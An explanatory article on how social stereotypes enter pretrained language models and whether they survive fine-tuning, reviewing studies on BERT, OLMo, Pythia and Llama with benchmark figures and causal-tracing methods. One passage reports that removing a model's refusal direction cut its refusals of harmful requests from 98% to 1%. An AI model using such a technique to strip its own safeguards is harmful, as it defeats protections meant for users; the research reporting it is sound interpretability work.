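# Why biases in pretrained language models persist after fine-tuning and why users rarely examine them

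## What a bias in a pretrained model is

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts, and the associations that writers make between social groups and particular jobs or traits. Anyone can see these associations in BERT, a model that Google published in 2018. BERT learned largely by guessing hidden words, so a user can hide a word in any sentence and see the model's likeliest guesses. *Bias and limitations*, a lesson in an online course from the AI company Hugging Face, gives BERT's top five guesses for two sentences, and the only job on both lists is waiter or waitress. For "This man works as a", the guesses are lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic. For "This woman works as a", they are nurse, waitress, teacher, maid and prostitute.

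Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)*, the documentation for a related version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, gives probabilities for a nearly identical pair of sentences. The model gives nurse a probability of 16.9% and waitress 15.0% for the woman, while the man's most likely job, lawyer, gets 4.8%. The five most likely jobs together account for about 45% of the probability for the woman and 18% for the man, so BERT's guesses about her are more concentrated as well as different. BERT's training text was English Wikipedia and 11,038 unpublished books, not hate sites.

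Hugging Face accompanies both demonstrations with a prediction that the bias will survive fine-tuning, the further training that fits BERT to a particular job. It tells its students that fine-tuning "won't make this intrinsic bias disappear", and its documentation warns that the bias will affect every fine-tuned version of the model. Hugging Face gives no test of either statement, but researchers have since run such tests, with conflicting results. BERT is still widely used, and Hugging Face's *BERT community* page lists 41.8 million downloads for the most popular version alone.

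### From corpus to task

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers assemble a corpus, hide part of it and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts the hidden part well. The result is a base model. BERT's developers selected 15% of the words at random, and the model had to recover them from the words on both sides. GPT-type models, also called causal models, predict each word from the words before it. Neither method requires people to label the text, so the corpus can be very large. Because pretraining takes so much data and computing power, well-funded organisations such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba do most of it.

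A base model of the GPT type continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. The organisation that built it therefore usually gives it further training, called post-training, first on example answers, then on human or automated judgements of which answers are better, and often on tasks with a reward for success. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage. BERT had no such stage, and its users adapt the base model directly to their own task. This difference matters because much of the older evidence on bias comes from models like BERT, while most present-day use involves assistants.

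The two common ways to adapt a model to a task are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as a few thousand labelled job applications, and changes the model's weights. Prompt adaptation leaves the weights as they are, and the user writes instructions or a few worked examples into the input. According to *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), people settle for prompting because they lack computing power, suitable data or expertise, or because the developer has not released the weights. A fine-tuning dataset is a second source of skewed associations, in addition to the pretraining corpus, as *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) points out. The examples in a prompt can also be skewed, and a prompt can steer the model's output, but it does not change the associations already in the weights.

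A model's provider and its deployer seldom belong to the same organisation. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) defines a provider as whoever makes a general-purpose model available to others, whether or not they built it. Meta is a provider through its Llama models, OpenAI through its paid interface, and Hugging Face through its library. A deployer builds the model into a product or an internal process, as the payments company Klarna did when it based a customer-service assistant on OpenAI's models. Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer that modifies a model heavily enough may also take on a provider's duties.

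A growing number of intermediaries stand between the two. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads from its library before 2022 and 39% in 2025, and that many of them compress, adapt and redistribute other people's base models. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Few of the people who made them can have had any say in what went into Qwen's training data.

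### What counts as a bias

Bias, in the sense that matters for BERT's job guesses, is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes social groups. "Systematic" excludes the single odd answer: the difference has to show up on average, over many inputs. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give a condition that makes this exact. Let $X_A$ and $X_B$ be inputs that concern groups A and B, $f$ the model, and $S$ a rule that turns each output into a number. The model is fair between the groups, as far as $S$ goes, if

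$$\mathbb{E}[S(f(X_A))] = \mathbb{E}[S(f(X_B))],$$

that is, if the average score is the same for both. For BERT, let $S$ be 1 when the guess is "nurse" and 0 otherwise. The average score is then simply the probability of "nurse", which is 0.169 for the woman. For the man it is below 0.028, because nurse does not reach his top five. The condition fails.

The result depends almost entirely on the choice of $S$, which the formula does not specify. A score that counted mentions of pregnancy would differ between women and men, and no one would object. Yang and colleagues present the condition as one reasonable definition among several. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues include the moral judgement in the definition by reserving the word "bias" for statistical associations that harm historically marginalised groups.

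Much of the literature is less careful about what "bias" means. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that they used "racial bias" for different things. Some used it to mean that a model places names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words, and others that a filter rates posts in African American English as more offensive. The first concerns how a model represents the people a text is about and the second how it treats the people who wrote it, so fixing one may not fix the other.

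Statisticians call an estimator biased if its average misses the true value, and by that standard a stereotyped model may have little bias. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the occupations which Llama 3 8B, a Meta model, links with men or women follow the stereotypes in a standard test set, whose makers had derived them from US labour statistics. They hold that a model is biased even if it reproduces the actual make-up of the workforce, because they see a skew between groups as a sign of structural bias that needs correcting. Somebody who only wanted to forecast how many nurses are women might disagree. But a hiring tool uses the model to assess individual applicants, and if a woman's biography describes operations she has performed, the share of women among surgeons is no evidence that she isn't one.

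Cognitive biases are a different kind of bias, a concept taken from psychology. They are systematic departures from rational judgement and need not involve a social group. In the framing effect, for example, a person prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", although the two are equivalent. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 such biases in language models to trace them to pretraining or later training. It compared a model's answers to a neutral question and a loaded version of it, which resembles the fairness condition with framings in place of groups. The 32 include stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group, but most are similar to framing, and findings about framing apply to gender or race only by analogy.

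### In the model, on the task, and who bears the harm

BERT's job guesses are an example of intrinsic bias, which researchers measure in a model's word probabilities or internal representations before anyone has given it a task. Steed and colleagues used a more refined measure. They computed the probability the model assigned to each pronoun in sentences of the form "she is a surgeon" and "he is a surgeon", then corrected for how probable the pronoun was when the occupation was hidden. Without that correction, a model that produced "he" more often everywhere would seem to associate men with every job.

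Extrinsic bias is bias in what a model does on a task. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned a successor of BERT to identify a person's occupation from an online biography, with 28 occupations to choose from. They first removed the pronouns from the texts, so the classifier could only pick up gender from other words, such as "mother". They then measured the true positive rate, which for surgeons is the share of actual surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. They computed it separately for biographies that had originally used "she" and those that had used "he". If the women's rate divided by the men's is below one, the classifier overlooks female surgeons more often than male ones.

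An intrinsic bias may never surface on a given task. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) offers the case of a model that copes badly with text in African American English. This could hurt Black users in many applications, but perhaps not in one that describes plants. (Readers who go to the literature should know that the terms are not uniform. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, for one, uses "extrinsic" for bias that comes from the fine-tuning data, wherever it shows.)

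Biases can also be distinguished by the harm they cause. Blodgett and colleagues separate representational harms, in which a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably or fails to recognise it, from allocational harms, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly. An image search for "doctor" that returns more men than women, an example from *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), causes representational harm. If an employer used the biography classifier to find candidates, and a surgeon lost an interview because it had not recognised her as a surgeon, the harm would be allocational.

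The distinction between bias inside a model and bias in its use does not quite match the distinction between representational harms, such as stereotyping, and material harms, such as lost jobs. For example, a chatbot can insult its user while doing an ordinary task, which is a representational harm that occurs in use. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) allows that stereotypes often contribute to unfair allocation but treats them as damaging in their own right, partly because they have long served to justify oppression.

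For years, researchers mostly assumed that stereotypes in a model would lead to allocational harm. Of the 146 papers that Blodgett and colleagues read, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, and four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers would show a stereotype in a model and mention résumé screening as a place where it might do damage, but not study the screening.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

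Steed and colleagues called that assumption the bias transfer hypothesis and stated it in a form that experiments can test. The strong form holds that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pretrained model carry over through fine-tuning and can cause harms specific to the new task. The weaker form holds that the pretrained model at least mostly determines those harms.

The labels are slightly awkward. The weaker form sounds more modest because it allows for other causes, but it still claims that the pretrained model is the main one. Suppose some of BERT's association between women and nursing survives in a recruitment classifier, but the employer's own records contribute twice as much to the outcome. A study that found this would show that bias had transferred, but it would also be evidence against the weaker form, because the pretrained model would not be the main cause.

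"Transfer" also suggests a cause, but Sivakumar and colleagues, who extend the hypothesis from fine-tuning to prompting, acknowledge that they and most earlier researchers have shown only correlations. The difference matters a great deal for fine-tuned models because the pretraining corpus and the task data come from the same society. Both may link surgeons with men, so a classifier could learn the link from the task data alone and still appear to have inherited it. To test whether the link was inherited, an experimenter has to change the pretrained model and see whether behaviour on the task changes with it.

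Who can best fix the problem depends on where the harm comes from. If pretrained biases largely become task harms, the provider can do the most good, because one repair to the base model would reach every product built on it, while a deployer would inherit the fault however carefully it curated its own data. If the task data matter more, fixing the base model does little for the rejected surgeon, and it is up to the deployer to check the data and test the system on the people it will affect. A deployer who can only write prompts is worse off than in either case, because if biases survive prompting, it can test for them or switch to another model but can't remove them from the weights.

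Raman and colleagues conclude that, while the hypothesis remains unsettled, a provider's fairness duties are more indirect than direct. These duties are to study the downstream effects of its training decisions and to disclose whom it supplies. They doubt that a provider could settle the question alone in any case. For example, a model stripped of racist language may no longer be able to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a house, because it has to recognise such language to find them.

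The same uncertainty makes it easy to shift blame. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani, Khani and colleagues trace the harm users suffer to both the pretrained model's biases and those added during adaptation, and say that identifying the source of a harm is crucial and difficult. If a model misjudges someone applying for a job, the same model may assess them again when they apply for another job, a loan or a tenancy. Raman and colleagues warn that unless someone knows which deployers use which model, the provider and deployer can each blame the other while the harm continues.

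## How pretraining puts biases into a model

In pretraining, a model does well if it gives a high probability to the next or hidden word that actually appears in the text. The loss on a single word is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{context}),$$

which is zero if the model gave the right word a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the corpus.

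Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences beginning "The nurse said that", of which 70 continue with "she" and 30 with "he". A model that gives each pronoun a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives "she" 0.7 and "he" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, the lowest any split can achieve. Training therefore moves the model towards 70–30, just as it teaches the model to prefer "she is" to "she are". The loss formula does not distinguish between grammar, fact and stereotype.

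Few phrases recur often enough for a model to learn each one separately. Much of what it picks up is which words tend to appear near each other, and a common measure of that is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For two words $u$ and $v$,

$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)},$$

where $P(u,v)$ is the share of short text windows that contain both words, and $P(u)$ and $P(v)$ are the shares that contain each. Take another invented corpus, of a million windows, with "nurse" in 1,000 of them and "she" in 100,000. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, a tenth of the "nurse" windows would contain "she", which makes 100. If the real number is 300, the PMI is $\log_2 3$, about 1.6 bits. Now let "he" appear in 200,000 windows and share 100 of them with "nurse", where chance predicts 200. Its PMI with "nurse" is −1 bit. The gap of about 2.6 bits shows how much more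 closely the corpus ties nurses to women than to men, after allowing for "he" being the commoner word.

### The early work on word vectors

Researchers first measured such associations in word vectors, which preceded models like BERT. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents one word. An algorithm learns it from the contexts in which the word appears, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. The differences between vectors also reflect meaning. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", and a program can use this to solve analogies.

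Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the same arithmetic produces the analogy in their title. Their vectors contained stereotypes even though they came from Google News articles, many by professional journalists. They used a program to generate 150 analogies for the pair "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd-workers to judge each one. At least half the workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the analogies, such as nurse and surgeon, while 72 were judged appropriate, such as queen and king. A second set of vectors, learned from a web crawl by a different algorithm, ordered occupations from female to male in much the same way (rank correlation 0.81).

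The skew also affected the similarity between gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". This helps explain why a classifier can still predict a person's gender from a biography after the pronouns are deleted.

They also warned against relying on phrase counts. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers will assume. Someone who counted only those two phrases would conclude that nursing is a male job. "Nurse" was still closer to women in the vectors, because the algorithm learned from every context in which the word appeared.

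A year later Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In the original test, people sort words under time pressure, and quicker responses to some pairings than to others suggest an association. The new test measured similarity between word vectors instead of reaction time. As *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains, it takes two sets of target words, such as technical and caring jobs, and two sets of attribute words, such as male and female terms. It then estimates how likely the observed difference in similarity would be if both sets of jobs were equally close to both genders. Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of known human biases this way. For example, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than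 African-American names were, a result that *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) later supported with larger word lists.

These tests examined finished vectors, so they showed that the algorithm had learned a stereotype from text, but not when it learned it or which part of the corpus was responsible. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presented a method for tracing a bias to its sources in the training text. To do the same for large language models, researchers need the corpus and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and most commercial developers publish neither. Two families of open models, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, have made this work possible.

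### When the associations appear

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from these two families, on two stereotype benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both use pairs of near-identical sentences. In one StereoSet-style pair, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other describes it as full of diligent people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length, so a model with no overall leaning would score 50%.

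The one-billion-parameter (1B) version of OLMo 2 was pretrained for about 1.9 million steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. Its bias scores rose most steeply in the first 130,000 steps, or 6.8% of pretraining. On the CrowS-Pairs bias benchmark, it scored 46.1% before training, 54.9% after 10,000 steps, 58.1% after 130,000 and 59.7% at the end. Nearly two-thirds of the rise therefore happened in about the first 0.5% of pretraining. The 7B and 13B versions and Pythia 1B also showed an early rise followed by a plateau, and in OLMo 2 the overall score barely changed in the later stages of training.

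Basic language ability developed over the same period. The LAMBADA test measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. After 10,000 training steps, OLMo 2 1B was about as uncertain of that word as if choosing among 14 equally likely candidates. The figure was below seven after 130,000 steps and below five by the end of training. A developer could not avoid the stereotypes by stopping training early, because a model that has not yet learned them can barely predict text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are themselves patterns of words that often appear together, so a model learns them from the same statistics that make it fluent.

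The correlation between the CrowS-Pairs score and LAMBADA performance is 0.96 over the first ten checkpoints. This only weakly supports the explanation, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will be highly correlated. An untrained model has random weights and can't have learned a stereotype, yet it scored 56.9% on the gender pairs and 20.7% on the religion pairs. Those scores must come from accidents of wording and length in the test sentences. By the end of pretraining, the gender score was 64.7% and the religion score was 43.2%, so the religion score had risen about three times as much but was still below 50%. The change in a score is therefore better evidence of what pretraining adds than the score itself.

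In a second analysis, Yahia and colleagues calculated, for each pair of test sentences, how much more strongly the training text linked the group to the stereotyped word than to its opposite. For example, they subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy". They counted two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. They then tested whether the pairs with the largest gaps in the corpus were also those in which the model favoured the stereotype most.

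A plain correlation could be misleading, because a model tends to give common words higher probabilities whatever they mean. The researchers therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the influence of other variables. They ranked the test pairs twice, by the gap in the corpus and by the model's leaning, and predicted each ranking from four controls: how common the shared words were, the sum and the difference of the frequencies of the words that differed, and the difference in sentence length. Then they correlated the parts of the two rankings that the controls did not predict.

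There was no positive correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards it was consistently positive on both benchmarks in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and in OLMo it stayed fairly stable. It also held within most kinds of bias, so the overall result did not come from a single category such as gender. This is much better evidence than the parallel curves because it links particular stereotypes in the model to particular associations in its training text. However, co-occurrence counts include sentences that reject a stereotype as well as those that repeat it, and the OLMo counts came from a sample of part of the corpus. The result is also only a correlation, so testing for cause would require changing the training text.

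### What changes with the recipe

Models trained on the same corpus can still differ in measured bias, and comparisons between corpora have to account for this variation. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training text. The models' final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, a spread of 3.94 points, and their StereoSet scores had a spread of 2.94 points. The seed that scored nearest 50% on one benchmark did not do so on the other, so a developer can't reduce bias just by choosing a seed.

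Scores for single categories varied far more, with a spread of 19.44 points for physical appearance. Yahia and colleagues conclude that an overall score can hide large differences within a category. However, much of the spread for physical appearance comes from the size of the test. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs in that category, so 19.44 points amount to 14 pairs. On gender, which has 320 pairs, the highest and lowest models were also 14 pairs apart, which comes to 4.38 points. If every model had decided the 72 appearance pairs by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 5.9 points, and the actual figure was 5.91. The appearance result may therefore reflect the small number of pairs more than the effect of the seeds.

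The data experiment used 25 models of a billion parameters, each trained on a different data recipe but with the same architecture and amount of training. Their CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8%, about twice the spread between seeds, and their StereoSet scores ranged from 59.4% to 63.7%. The choice of text therefore matters, but every recipe produced a model that favoured the stereotyped sentence more than half the time on both benchmarks. The pattern across categories was also similar, with disability having the highest average score on CrowS-Pairs and sexual orientation the lowest.

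Removing Reddit text, an obvious possible source of bias, from the Dolma corpus had mixed effects. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but race scores moved in opposite directions, and overall scores shifted by only 0.1 and 0.6 points. The effects of mixing corpora were just as unpredictable. A model trained on a blend of 75% DCLM-Baseline (a filtered web corpus) and 25% Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than models trained on either corpus alone.

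Many developers also filter their training text with a classifier that rates each document's quality. The results below, all from Yahia and colleagues, are for models trained on either a whole corpus or its best-rated part.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC (web text) | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by general quality | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
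| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by general quality | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by educational quality | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by educational quality | 52.0% | 60.0% |

On CrowS-Pairs, the general quality filter made the first corpus worse and the second better. On StereoSet, it made both worse. None of these changes is larger than the spread between seeds, so chance may account for some of them. The pattern is clearer for the educational filter, with scores falling on both benchmarks and falling further when the filter is stricter. The drop of about seven points on CrowS-Pairs is well outside the range of the ten seeds, although the seed runs used smaller models and each recipe had only one run. Whether a filter helps seems to depend on what it selects for, and a "high-quality" corpus isn't necessarily less stereotyped.

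### Larger models and different sources

In an older experiment, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) varied both model size and training data. For *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, they trained 12 small versions of BERT in four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters. At each size, one model learned from English Wikipedia, one from Common Crawl (a very large and largely unmoderated collection of web pages) and one from both. One might expect larger models to be more biased, since they fit the text and its skew more closely.

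The effect of model size depended on the training text and the kind of bias. To measure gender bias, the researchers used the same corrected pronoun probabilities as Steed and colleagues, over 28 occupations. The gap between "he" and "she" grew slightly with size in the Wikipedia models, shrank in the Common Crawl models and showed no consistent trend in the mixed ones. To measure bias against about 50 social groups, such as Muslims and elderly people, they had each model complete short descriptions and used a second program to rate how negative the completions were. Larger models generally wrote more negative completions whatever their training text, and the Common Crawl models wrote the most negative ones overall.

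Ali and colleagues looked for the same differences in the text. Male pronouns occurred with "professor" and "teacher" significantly more often in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl, while female pronouns occurred with "nurse" and "teacher" more often in Common Crawl. Sentences about nearly every social group were more negative in Common Crawl. A developer who switched from one source to the other would therefore replace one bias with another. Wikipedia, which is moderated, was less negative about minorities but in some respects more skewed about gender, partly because most of its biographies are about men.

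These models were tiny by present standards and were trained for only 8,000 steps, with no repeated runs to show how much of the result was chance. The trends can't be extended to current systems with any confidence. Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023), in *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, covered more models, using 39 existing ones to find which of 30 features best predicted their scores. The most important groups of features were model size, the training objective and the method of splitting text into units (tokenization). But they trained no models themselves, so they couldn't vary one feature at a time. Existing models that share a tokenizer often share an architecture and a corpus too, so the analysis doesn't show which of these features would lower the bias if a developer changed it alone.

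### Whether a model exaggerates its corpus

A model that predicted its corpus perfectly would reproduce the skew in it without adding to it, but real models may amplify it. By 2018 there was evidence that models trained to label images could show more gender bias than their training data, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* points out. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in language by comparing an earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with Dolma, the corpus it was trained on.

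They chose 220 occupations, sampled 100,000 documents for each, and counted how often words such as "she" or "husband" appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. To test the model, they wrote 23 openings for each occupation that did not mention gender, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They collected 50 continuations of each opening under each of four settings for how the model picks words, which produced about a million texts from the base model. They kept only the texts that contained male terms or female terms but not both.

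In the corpus, only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones, and "homemaker" was the most female at 84.8%. Women's share of these mentions was also lower than their share of the workforce in US labour statistics. Thaler and colleagues measured how far the gender split for each occupation was from even, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. The average was 0.25 for the corpus, equivalent to a split of 75 to 25, and 0.35 for the base model, equivalent to 85 to 15.

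Women's share of the texts was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the model's output than in the corpus. It fell by 15.7 points for farming, fishing and forestry, and by 14.1 for installation and repair. It rose only in the cleaning group (homemakers, cleaners, housekeepers and janitors). The choice of prompt and of the method for selecting words explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, so an unusual choice of either is unlikely to have caused these differences.

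The researchers describe this as amplification, which could mean either exaggerated stereotypes or a general shift towards men. If the model exaggerated stereotypes, women's share should fall in male-dominated jobs and rise in female-dominated ones. Instead, it mostly fell in both, including in healthcare support (down 2.2 points) and personal care (down 5.6). The steep falls in manual work and the rise in cleaning do suggest that the model also exaggerated stereotypes somewhat. The comparison is inexact, because the corpus figures come from individual sentences and the model figures from whole texts, excluding those that mentioned both genders. That difference may explain some of the 8.5 points.

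The evidence for a link between corpus and model is stronger than the evidence for how much the model amplifies the corpus's bias. Across all the prompts and settings, the occupations with the fewest women in Dolma also tended to have the fewest women in the base model's output. Later tuning raised women's share in most occupations but did not remove this pattern. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) also found that the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted through post-training.

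## What later training leaves unchanged inside the model

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and, like pretraining, adjusts each one slightly to lower the loss on the latest batch of examples. A weight that has no effect on the loss for the new examples does not change. An association between nurses and women can therefore survive because nothing in the new data contradicts it.

Take the invented model that continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 70% of the time. It gives every possible next word a raw score and turns the scores into probabilities. During fine-tuning, the pressure on the score for "she" after that phrase is proportional to

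$$r\,(f - 0.7),$$

where $r$ is the share of the new training predictions that come after the phrase, and $f$ is the share of those in which the text continues with "she". A negative value pushes the score down. If a company fine-tunes the model on questions about invoices, $r$ is zero and there is no pressure. If the new text mentions nurses with the same skew as the old, $f$ is 0.7 and again there is none. Only text with a different split pushes the model away from 70%, and it pushes very weakly if the phrase is rare. In practice each weight serves many phrases at once, so training on invoices may shift the nurse's pronoun by accident, but the accident has no reason to bring it closer to even.

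Fine-tuning is also short. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 5,500 steps, while pretraining the much smaller OLMo 2 1B took about 1.9 million steps. Yahia and colleagues measured how much post-training changes the weights by using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median similarity between base and post-trained weights was 0.9999 for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.995 for OLMo 2 1B and 0.987 for Llama 3.2 1B.

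Such small changes are enough to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Similar weights therefore don't show whether a bias has survived, and researchers have had to look at what the weights do.

### Old circuits and new ones

One way to find what fine-tuning leaves unchanged is to search for a circuit, a small set of a model's components that together perform one job. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 7B keeps track of objects. The model was given the locations of seven objects, in sentences such as "The apple is in box F", and had to complete "Box F contains the". It does much of this tracking with attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. With all but 72 heads disabled, the model's accuracy stayed at 66%.

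The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama. In Vicuna, which was fine-tuned on conversations with a chatbot, the heads achieved 97% of the full model's accuracy. In two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, they achieved 89% and 88%. Arithmetic training had raised the full model's accuracy to 82%, and the original heads alone reached 72% or 73%, so fine-tuning had improved the existing circuit. The circuit had also grown, since a new search in the arithmetic models found 175 heads, including nearly all the original ones.

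Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They mapped where in the network a model draws on a fact, such as which country a city is in. For Llama, the base and post-trained maps correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The researchers had set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the correlations mainly show that the peaks coincide. They also looked for a "direction" in the model's internal state, a pattern of numbers that separates true statements from false ones. The base model's direction could flip the post-trained model's true-or-false answers about as well as that model's own direction could.

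The refusal direction did change. When Du and colleagues removed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own refusal direction, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 1%. When they removed the base model's refusal direction from the Instruct model instead, refusals fell only to 95%. This fits the account of fine-tuning above, because post-training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests but offers little reward for changing how it stores its knowledge of cities.

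Those two studies looked at abilities rather than social bias, and two others that looked at bias found less stability. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, ranked the connections between a model's components, called edges, by how much each contributed to a bias about nationalities. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on the works of Shakespeare. They report that the bias stayed the same but the top-ranked edges changed noticeably. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, did the same for a tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". After training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of the 300 edges most important for positivity towards "we", Llama 3 8B kept about half, and Llama 2 7B kept only 2%, or six edges.

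However, these lists can change without any training. Chandna and colleagues found that adding "As expected," before "Afghan people are so" produced a list that overlapped very little with the original. Llama 2 also has more than 540,000 candidate edges, so small changes in their scores could change which ones rank in the top 300. The results are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning builds a new mechanism for an old bias. Even if it does, the change in mechanism doesn't help the people the bias affects.

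### Tracing a stereotype through the network

Yahia and colleagues looked for something coarser than single edges, namely the layers and word positions that matter for a stereotype. (A layer is one of the successive stages through which a model processes text.) They used StereoSet sentence pairs about gender, race and profession. With the pair that describes Italy as full of lazy or of diligent people, their method, called causal tracing, works like this:

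1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences normally, and the researchers record its internal state at every word and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Italy", which makes it hard for the model to tell which group the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean state, at a single word and layer, and see how much of the preference for the stereotype returns.

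They measure the preference in each run by the log-probability difference, or LPD:

$$\text{LPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log P(x_i^{\text{stereo}}) - \log P(x_i^{\text{anti}})\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentence pairs, and each log-probability is averaged over the units of text in the sentence. A positive LPD means that the model assigns higher log-probability to the stereotyped sentences on average. Unlike the StereoSet score, the LPD reflects how strongly a model favors the stereotype, not only how often.

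The normalised indirect effect, or NIE, is the share of the lost preference that the restored state brings back:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{\text{LPD}_{\text{restored}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LPD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the LPD is 0.10 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.08 in the restored run. The noise removed 0.08 of the preference and restoring the state brought back 0.06, so the NIE is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. A state with an NIE near zero contributes little to the preference by itself.

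Yahia and colleagues traced bias through base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Restoring the group word's state at the first layer recovered 58% to 82% of the lost preference in the base models and 62% to 80% in the post-trained ones. They repeated this at every layer for the group word, the stereotyped word and the token just before the stereotyped word. NIE differed by at most 0.17 between a base model and its post-trained version.

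### Moving states between models

Two models could use the same locations but store different information there. To test this, Yahia and colleagues inserted a clean state from the base model into the corrupted run of the post-trained model, and then did the reverse. If post-training had changed how a model represents the group, a state from the other version should restore less of the preference than the model's own state.

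At the group word in the first layer, it made almost no difference which version supplied the state. The NIE changed by at most 0.024, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. That result alone is unsurprising, since the first layer has done little processing beyond encoding the word, and post-training had barely changed the weights. The similar results at later layers are better evidence that the representations survived. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that inserting facts from a post-trained model into its base model often failed, which they took as evidence that post-training had developed new representations of knowledge. Yahia and colleagues found no such evidence for stereotypes, although their models were much smaller.

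The strength of the preferences did change a little. This table gives the change in clean LPD from each base model to its post-trained version:

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Only three of the nine changes have confidence intervals that exclude zero, and all three are increases: gender and profession in OLMo, and profession in Qwen. The 8.9% fall in Llama could be due to chance, because its interval runs from −19.6% to +2.1%.

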